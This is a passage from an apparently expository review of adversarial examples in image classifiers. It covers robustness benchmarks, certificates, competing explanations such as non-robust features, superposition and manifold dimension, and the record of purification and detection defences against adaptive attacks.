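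The penalty probably does not measure distance from a manifold. For each class, a small generator turns random latent numbers into features. The training objective, as printed, pairs each random draw with an unrelated image of the class and minimises the squared difference. The generator would do this best by always outputting the average features of the class, which would shrink the manifold to a single point. The gains could then come from drawing attacked images towards the centre of their class.

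The main experiments also use only pixel attacks and unbalanced data. They give no evidence that the method protects against larger changes along the data manifold, such as those in the latent attacks of Lin and colleagues.

### Progress on the standard benchmarks

The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 8/255 was 47% in 2018 and has risen substantially since. Part of the improvement came from more data. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% by adding training images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. Later models have passed that result, though *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing framework, still describes it as the state of the art.

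Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under attack in 2024, after working out how robustness depends on the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of generated images. Using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, they predicted that this accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks within the budget change what the picture shows. On this estimate, no classifier could reach 100% on the benchmark, but the best models would still be about 15 points short of what is possible.

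The current record in Bunzel's catalogue is 75.28%, achieved by a network that uses MeanSparse, a method Amini and colleagues published in 2024. MeanSparse is applied after training and suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average values. The gain from this step suggests that other methods could follow a different curve from the scaling laws, which describe one family of training methods.

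| Benchmark | Pixel budget | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse networks hold all three records. The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the attacker has half the budget. Bunzel's study dates from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models, so these may not be the best results anyone has obtained.

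Robust networks also still differ greatly from people in which images they confidently assign to a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measures how varied these images are for 18 networks. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural pictures of a class varied along about 10. More robust networks had lower figures, but even the best were far above the figure for natural pictures.

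The measurement method may exaggerate the contrast. Each search started from random noise and stopped as soon as the network was more than 90% confident. If a tiny change was enough, the final image was still almost entirely noise, and a set of such images varies in nearly every dimension. A more robust network requires larger changes, which would lower its figure even if the full set of images it classifies with that confidence were just as varied.

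### What a certificate guarantees

A stronger attack could lower any of the accuracies above. Certified training instead aims for a guarantee by minimising a calculated upper bound on the loss over the epsilon ball. If the bound is low enough for a given input, no change within the ball can alter the network's answer.

Xian and colleagues give a simple certificate of this kind. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most $r$ moves the network's features by at most $Lr$, and that the final layer computes each class's score with a weight vector of length 1. Each score can then change by at most $Lr$. If the correct class leads the runner-up by $\gamma$, the attacker can reduce the lead by at most $2Lr$, so the answer is safe for every

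$$r < \frac{\gamma}{2L}.$$

With a lead of 0.4 and $L = 10$, the answer can't change unless some pixel value changes by at least 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps. The paper also claims that a wide enough angle between the classes protects every input against changes up to a fixed budget. That can't be right in general, because an input whose two highest scores are equal has no lead, whatever the angle.

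A certificate covers every picture in the ball, including those the data source could produce. If the certified answer is correct and the true label stays the same throughout the ball, the ball contains no adversarial examples, in-distribution or otherwise.

The guarantee covers only pictures inside the ball. As with the striped awning, a slight camera movement can take a picture far outside it, where a certificate for changes of up to 8 brightness steps doesn't apply. The network could even have a valid certificate for the picture taken before the move and another for the picture taken after it, yet label the same object differently in each.

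## Whether the cause lies in the data or in what the network has learned

Robust accuracy and certificates describe how close a network's errors are to its inputs, but not why those errors exist. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. If networks rely on faint patterns that really do predict the label, the remedy is to remove those patterns from the data or stop the network from using them. If networks store more concepts than they have room for, they need more room or fewer concepts. If networks confidently classify far too many images as, for example, cats, training has to shrink the set of images they classify that way.

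### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale features to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

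$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

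To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took each training image and chose a new label for it, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They altered the image slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels.
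4. They tested that network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new labels at random, and in the other they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label. Restricted ImageNet, the second dataset in the table, groups part of ImageNet into a few broad categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
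| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the small changes might have added a little visible evidence for the new label, and Goh later found a small effect of this kind. The other version is harder to explain that way. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise dogs by their visible shape will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something else from the altered images that also identifies real cats.

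Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. To make a training image labelled "dog", for example, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal features for it matched those for a particular dog picture. Standard training on such images produced a network with some robustness. When they made the images using a network without adversarial training, the new network had good accuracy on unperturbed images but almost no robustness.

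The gain was limited when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255, the standard budget. Ordinary training on the cleaned-up images gave 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the cleaned-up images still contain non-robust features. Nobody has yet shown that cleaning the data can replace adversarial training at this budget.

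### Errors that belong to one network

Some adversarial examples don't seem to involve predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs. To identify them, they trained four more networks with the same design but different starting weights, and measured how much an attack on the original network changed the average output of the other four. A large change suggests that the attack altered a pattern all the networks had learned from the data, while little or no change suggests a flaw specific to the attacked network.

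Examples from an ordinary attack and examples designed not to fool the other networks behave differently when the image is flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured, as the training images had been. With adversarial changes of up to 16/255, the ordinary examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while the others returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran had already found that a network trained on such non-transferable examples does not learn to classify ordinary images.

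Crawford and colleagues found that many of the successful attacks with very small budgets on an ordinary network were bugs, meaning errors that come from the particular network, while attacks with larger budgets mostly changed shared patterns. Adversarial training protected against both, and on CIFAR-10 it took changes of about 32/255 to alter the shared patterns substantially. So removing every non-robust feature from the data might still leave the bugs.

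Non-robust features are in-distribution in one sense, because they help to classify unaltered test images. But an altered image of a dog, for example, combines the dog's body with faint patterns typical of cats, and the data source may never produce that combination. If it sometimes does, a network that relies on the patterns will misclassify some real dogs, and those mistakes count towards its test error. The relabelling experiment doesn't measure how often the source produces such images.

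### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

If non-robust features help with ordinary images, a network that ignores them may become less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$, which equals the label $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

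With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the average of all of them has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move the mean of this average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the same rule is then wrong about 99.9% of the time.

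Any other accurate classifier has the same problem. Let $e_1$ be its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and $e_2$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is misleading. Its ordinary error rate is

$$\delta = 0.95\,e_1 + 0.05\,e_2.$$

The attack makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class. An input whose strong feature was right now looks exactly like an unaltered input from the opposite class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier gets the altered input right only if it would have got that unaltered one wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore

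$$0.95\,e_2 + 0.05\,e_1 \le 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More data can't raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures.

The proof also shows that the attack changes the most probable label of a typical input, which makes this example open to dispute. After the attack, the weak features favour the opposite class by $e^{18}$ to 1, while the strong feature favours the original class by only 19 to 1, so the opposite class is about 3.5 million times as likely. The altered input is in-distribution, and a classifier that changes its answer is following the evidence correctly.

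In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues dispute claims of an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. They prove that if the reference classifier always chooses the most probable label, some classifier has both the lowest possible ordinary error and no adversarial risk. Tsipras and colleagues could reply that a photograph of a cat is still one after someone tampers with it. A defender who has to recover the original label then does face a trade-off, but it doesn't come from misjudging what the altered input most resembles.

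The two positions agree if no allowed change alters the most probable label. Suggala and colleagues call this a margin condition and show that, when it holds, there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy even under the usual definition. They cite a user study in which CIFAR-10 failed the condition at changes of 0.1 per pixel value, about 25 brightness steps, but leave open whether it holds at the usual budgets. The 727 images that lost their label in Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggest that it fails for some images even at 8 steps. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) shows more generally that robustness reduces accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

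Tsipras and colleagues also measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on real, unaltered images. It improved accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but with more training images it reduced accuracy below that of a normally trained network. However, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalogue labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, close to the 95.3% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with ordinary training. Much of the accuracy loss in early robust networks was therefore avoidable, although the newer network also benefited from years of other improvements.

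Some errors off the data manifold can be removed without changing any answer on real data. In an example from Suggala and colleagues, only a few input coordinates ever vary and the rest are always zero. Training never adjusts the weights on the zero coordinates, so they keep their random starting values. The network can classify all the data correctly, yet an attacker can fool it by making small changes to those coordinates. Setting their weights to zero would remove these errors. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) similarly separates the risk along the manifold from the risk perpendicular to it, and suggests that this may leave room to improve robustness without losing accuracy.

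### More concepts than dimensions

In the superposition explanation, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its internal activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If the network needs to represent 100 features in that layer, most of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

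Suppose concept $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is active to degree $a_i$. The layer holds the sum of all the $a_i v_i$, and reading concept $j$ back from it gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It is usually small because an ordinary image activates only a few concepts. But if 100 other concepts each overlap with concept $j$ by 0.2, an attacker who raises each of them by only 0.05 adds 1 to the reading for $j$, and the network then behaves as if concept $j$ were fully present.

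Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a task with an exact correct answer. The input contains a group of numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into $m$ units, then computes a score for each of the $k$ classes. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the classes have to share directions.

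Since this network is linear, the most effective change of a given $\ell_2$ length has a simple formula. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ is the direction from which the network reads the score for class $j$, the best change for turning answer $j$ into answer $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Projected gradient descent found nearly the same changes as the formula, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means an identical direction). When the network had as many units as classes, the attack found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget tested. This is strong evidence for the toy task, but the wider network can also compute every sum exactly, so removing superposition made it possible to remove ordinary test errors along with the adversarial ones.

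The experiment offers another reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the input numbers were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their concepts differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. An attack that fools several networks may therefore exploit the way they all compress the data, so transfer alone doesn't prove that the attack uses the kind of predictive pattern Ilyas and colleagues describe.

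In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) changed superposition and robustness in turn. Their toy network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They changed superposition by varying how often each feature was active, because networks pack more features together when each one is rare. More superposition generally made the reconstruction easier to disrupt, but this vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

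Gorton and Lewis then trained similar networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and used less superposition. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Many robust networks also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. However, these networks have no classes or labels, and the experiments measure reconstruction error instead of wrong answers.

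### Superposition in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they acknowledge that they cannot show how much it contributes. Instead, they compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet18 networks using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training may also teach a network to ignore fine detail. That alone could make its activations simpler, in which case the reduced superposition might be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

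Adversarial images also activated more features. In the last stage of ResNet18, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so an attack doesn't have to activate many extra features there.

Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. When this layer had two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16, but the attack still succeeded on some images, unlike in the toy task. Widening that layer therefore doesn't remove the errors, though superposition may remain in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient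 to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

If superposition is the main cause, robust networks need more units or must represent fewer concepts. Gorton and Lewis see this as a trade-off, because superposition lets a small network behave like a larger one. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that use superposition to generally leave the data manifold, because they activate concepts in combinations that natural data doesn't. The toy task shows that whether such attacks leave the distribution depends on how it is defined. When the task's input numbers are independent, the source can produce any combination of values between 0 and 1, so an altered input within that range is in the support, however improbable it is.

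### The size of a perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli give a geometrical explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They trace adversarial examples to the size of a network's perceptual manifolds, the sets of all images that it assigns to one class with a confidence above 0.9. From the images that their search finds, they calculate the variance in each principal direction, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values, and combine these into a participation ratio:

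$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is only about 3.9.

The earlier figures of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 10 for natural pictures of a class are participation ratios. A nearest-neighbour method gave about 20 for the natural pictures. The volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not. CLIP behaved similarly. The set of images that matched a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

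The noise that each search starts from could account for nearly all of the ordinary network's participation ratio. A million images of pure random noise, as many as in the study's largest sample, would have a ratio of about 3,063.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions. They place both its centre and a starting image at random in the $D$-dimensional cube of possible images. Each coordinate of the difference between two such points has a variance of $1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6$. The $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore add $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance. In the other $d$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers some of that distance. Altogether,

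$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2, \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i^2},$$

where the $r_i$ are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

In the paper's example, $D$ is 3,072 and the semi-axes are spread evenly between 6 and 30, so $R_{\text{eff}}$ is about 19.3. An ellipsoid of 20 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 509. For one with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives $(22.6 - 19.3)^2$, or about 11, but the paper reports about 50. The paper's figure is right for the ellipsoid itself, since calculating its nearest point directly gives about 52. The formula gives too low a value because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, ignoring how close the surface comes to the centre along the short axes.

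A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image only 1.7. The toy model thus explains why a region with more dimensions would be closer, but not why it would be close enough for an imperceptible attack.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, which were also farther from random starting images. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250. A few of their classes came closer to natural pictures, with ratios between 80 and 140, and the search sometimes turned noise into a recognisable deer, dog or horse. On this account, training has to reduce the dimension much further before adversarial examples disappear.

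### Whether lower dimension is the cure

A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness, because adversarial training could produce both. Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition directly in their toy network and then measured robustness, but this study didn't do the same with dimension.

The confidence threshold also affects the comparison. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of 60–70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes typical test images for a robust network but not for an ordinary one. Multiplying a network's output scores by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge its perceptual manifolds without changing its decisions or its true robust accuracy.

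The second estimate of dimension uses the ratio between each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. It comes out too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. The figures of at least 500 for the ordinary network and about 150 for the most robust ones are therefore lower bounds, and they were still rising when the sample reached a million images.

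The true dimension must be 3,072 for all these networks. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if it exceeds 0.9 for one image, it also exceeds 0.9 for all images close enough to it, in every direction. A perfectly robust classifier would also need such a full-dimensional region around each photograph. The networks therefore differ in how far their regions stretch in each direction, which the participation ratio describes better than a count of dimensions.

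Robustness also does not always require a low participation ratio. Suppose that only ten of an image's 3,072 values vary, between 0 and 0.2 in one class and between 0.8 and 1 in the other, while the rest are always 0. A classifier that averages those ten values and ignores the others labels all such images correctly, and no change smaller than 0.3 per value can make it misclassify them. It also gives confident answers to images whose other 3,062 values are noise, so its perceptual manifolds have a participation ratio of more than 3,000, while the natural images of each class have a ratio of at most ten.

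Confident answers to noise matter even less for in-distribution errors, because photographing a cat or a dog doesn't produce such images. An in-distribution adversarial example occurs when, for instance, a realistic picture of a dog falls within the region that the network labels "cat". The participation ratio doesn't measure how much that region overlaps with the set of realistic dog pictures. The ordinary network in the study misclassified about 5% of unaltered test photographs, and it could keep making the same mistakes even if it were trained further to reject every noise image.

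## Detecting altered inputs and projecting them back onto the data

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and screen or modify its input. They exploit the fact that an ordinary attack moves a picture almost straight off the data manifold. A detector can reject a picture to which a generative model assigns low probability, and a purifier can replace it with a nearby picture that has high probability under the model.

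PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues published in 2017, both detected altered images and moved them back towards the training data. It used a network that estimates the probability of each pixel's value from the pixels before it. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability for the whole image. The detector flagged an image if its probability was low compared with those of the training images. The purifier went through the pixels in order and replaced each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original.

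The purifier's choices gave projected gradient descent no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the purifier normally but calculated the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This approximation works when the purified picture is close to the input. The attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

### How diffusion purifiers have fared

Newer purifiers use diffusion models. Such a purifier first adds noise to the incoming picture over several steps,

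$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture survives the step. It then runs the model's denoising steps to get back to a clean picture. The noise is meant to drown out the attack, but it drowns out some of the picture too. *ADBM* (2024) reports that adding noise for more steps steadily raises robust accuracy and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

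DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, appeared in 2022 with a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, collect the results of later tests:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack with estimated gradients (original test) | 70.64% |
| Projected gradient descent with full gradients, averaged over random draws | 46.84% |
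| A similar attack in *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| An attack that knows the purifier's random numbers | 16.8% |

The 46.84% figure comes from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). Its attack runs the purifier many times with different noise and averages the gradients to find a change that works for most draws of the noise. In both this test and the one in *ADBM*, DiffPure performs at about the level adversarial training had reached by 2018, far below the current record of 75.28%.

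The last row of the table assumes that the attacker knows the random numbers the defence draws when it runs, which white-box access doesn't usually include. If the defender keeps these numbers secret and draws new ones each time, a single attack fails more than 16.8% of the time. But the figure shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the numbers.

The middle figures may still be too high. *FlowPure* (2025) says the robustness of diffusion purifiers is often overestimated because long chains of random steps obscure the gradient. It names DiffHammer as the strongest attack on these purifiers at the time. DiffHammer searches for the random paths on which purification is most likely to fail. The computation required is a further obstacle, since an attacker who wants full gradients has to trace them back through every denoising step.

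*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the shortcut that broke PixelDefend remains fairly effective against purifiers that blur or compress a picture, since these return something close to their input. But diffusion models make large changes even to unaltered pictures, so the shortcut gives the wrong gradient for them. Surviving this attack is therefore not a serious test of a diffusion purifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) makes the same point about defences in general, including purifiers that use image compression to move pictures back towards natural ones.

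### What the purifier does to a picture

Liu and Wei found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images moved them farther from the originals, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that purification succeeds by undoing the attack. The attack moved images an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.08 from the originals, and after purification they were 3.64 away. The largest change to any pixel value grew from 0.031 to 0.316. A standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. A version of the purifier with no randomness in its denoising steps also left images farther from the originals than the attack had.

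Purification made the attacked images, as a group, statistically more like unaltered ones. But across purifiers and noise levels, a closer match didn't reliably come with greater robustness.

Liu and Wei then separated the effect of the random numbers from the effect of the input. They took pictures scattered around an original, at an average distance of 1.00 from their common centre. Purification increased this distance to 3.28 when each picture got new random numbers, but reduced it to 0.24 when all the pictures got the same ones. The purifier thus moves a picture a long way in a direction that the attacker didn't choose, and shrinks the differences between nearby inputs to about a quarter. This helps the defender because networks tolerate random changes far better than adversarial ones.

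On this account, the measured robustness has two parts. One is the shrinking, which protects the classifier even if the attacker knows the random numbers. The other arises because the attacker prepares a change for one set of random numbers and the defence uses another. This second part can disappear if the attacker gets better at guessing the numbers or averaging over them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purification rarely restores the original picture and mostly suppresses or redirects the change.

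According to Liu and Wei, the purifier shrinks changes that lead off the manifold and largely preserves those along it. This is desirable, because a change along the manifold could be a real difference between two pictures. But it also means that an in-distribution error, such as an 8 with a missing tail like those Stutz and colleagues found with their latent attack, would probably reach the classifier with its tail still missing.

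Purifiers can also damage images that haven't been attacked. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that diffusion purifiers lower a classifier's accuracy on images that differ slightly from the training data, especially when the colours have changed. The purifier pulls such images towards the data it learned from. A purifier trained directly to preserve the classifier's performance did less damage, though the comparison used only attacks that weren't designed against the purifier.

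### A guarantee for exact projection

Suppose instead that somebody knew the data manifold exactly and could always find the nearest point on it. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* proves what this would achieve. Let $g$ be the generator that produces the data. From any classifier $f$, define a new one that gives every picture the label of the nearest picture that $g$ can produce:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(g(z^*)), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|g(z) - x\|.$$

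The theorem relates the new classifier's unconstrained robustness to its in-distribution robustness, the distances to the nearest picture of any kind and the nearest generated picture that get a different answer:

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{\text{in}}(x).$$

The proof needs only the triangle inequality:

1. Start from a picture $x$ that the generator can produce. It is its own nearest point, so $\tilde{f}(x) = f(x)$.
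2. Let $x'$ be any picture to which $\tilde{f}$ gives a different answer, and let $p$ be the generated picture nearest to $x'$. Because $x$ is also a generated picture, $p$ can't be farther from $x'$ than $x$ is, so $\|p - x'\| \le \|x - x'\|$.
3. Going from $x$ to $p$ by way of $x'$ therefore gives $\|x - p\| \le 2\|x - x'\|$.
4. The classifier $f$ gives $p$ a different answer from $x$, and $p$ is a generated picture, so $\|x - p\|$ is at least $r_{\text{in}}(x)$. Hence $\|x - x'\|$ is at least half of $r_{\text{in}}(x)$.

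How much this would help depends on the network. For the most vulnerable quarter of images in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, exact projection would raise the unconstrained figure from 0.02% of the average image length to at least 0.295%, about fifteen times as much. For the most accurate network on photographs of house numbers, the guarantee would be 1.55%, which hardly improves on the 1.4% that the network already had. (Both guarantees would be lower if a better attack found closer in-distribution errors.)

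The second step of the proof relies on the fact that an exact projection never moves the attacked picture farther than its distance from the original. Diffusion purifiers can move it farther. In Liu and Wei's measurements, the average distance from the original was 1.08 for the attacked picture and 3.64 for the purified one, so the purifier moved the picture by at least 2.56 on average. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for diffusion purifiers, even though people often describe them as projecting pictures onto the manifold.

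### What even exact projection leaves in place

If the generator can produce the adversarial image, exact projection returns it unchanged, and the classifier makes the same mistake. The error set $E$, the test error and the in-distribution robustness all stay the same.

The same proof also shows when projection guarantees correct labels for pictures off the manifold. If the original classifier is right on every generated picture within $2\epsilon$ of $x$, and all of these pictures have the same true label as $x$, then with exact projection it gives that label to every picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$, on or off the manifold. Projection would therefore remove all the off-manifold errors around such an $x$, but it does not protect against in-distribution errors.

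An attacker can exploit the factor of two. Suppose an in-distribution error lies $1.5\epsilon$ from $x$, beyond the attacker's budget of $\epsilon$, and no other generated pictures are nearby. The attacker can move the picture slightly more than $0.75\epsilon$ towards the error, which leaves it closer to the error than to $x$. The projection then moves it the rest of the way, and the classifier gets the resulting picture wrong.

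### Detectors against an attacker who knows about them

Detecting an altered image is easier than purifying it, because detection doesn't require reconstructing the original. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and all ten failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

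Getting past a detector usually means changing what the search maximises. If the detector gives each picture a suspicion score $s$, for instance, the attacker can look for a change that maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, s(x+\delta),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it matters to look innocent. The researchers who built the detectors had found properties that separated adversarial examples from natural images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that these properties weren't intrinsic to adversarial examples. They belonged to the attacks that people had been using, which had no reason to avoid them.

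*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt detectors by proving that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier.

Tramèr calls a detector robust on a picture $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ itself correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or refuses to answer. Refusing an unaltered picture counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything. Given such a detector, the following classifier never refuses and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$:

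1. Run the detector on the picture received, $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a picture $x$, and $\hat{x}$ is an altered version within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the detector labels $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find a picture within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is one. Any picture the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the detector's label for it is also right.

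The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for changes of up to $\epsilon$. The detector checks every picture within $\epsilon/2$ of its input, returns their label if they all share one, and otherwise rejects the input. If the classifier is robust on an unaltered picture $x$, the detector accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. For an altered version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the picture halfway between the two is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier labels that picture correctly, and the detector can accept $\hat{x}$ only with the same label. However, the detector rejects or mislabels unaltered pictures on which the classifier isn't robust, so its ordinary accuracy may be no better than the classifier's robust accuracy.

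Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a code sends each bit three times, its valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. It can correct one flip by choosing the nearer valid message. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

### What published detectors had implicitly claimed

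Detection claims are hard to judge on their own. Tramèr compares a hypothetical detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to a hypothetical classifier with 90% at 4/255. The two claims are equivalent apart from the computation required, but many researchers would accept the detector's figure more readily because detection sounds easier. They would doubt the classifier's because the best classifiers of the time reached only about 79% at 4/255 without extra training data.

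He then worked out what the results for 14 published detectors implied. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy, he estimated it by subtracting the detector's false-alarm rate, its missed-attack rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This counts some failures twice, so the robust accuracy claimed may have been even higher. For 12 of the 14, the result implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed at least 75% robust accuracy for their detector against $\ell_2$ changes of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier had 30% against changes half that size.

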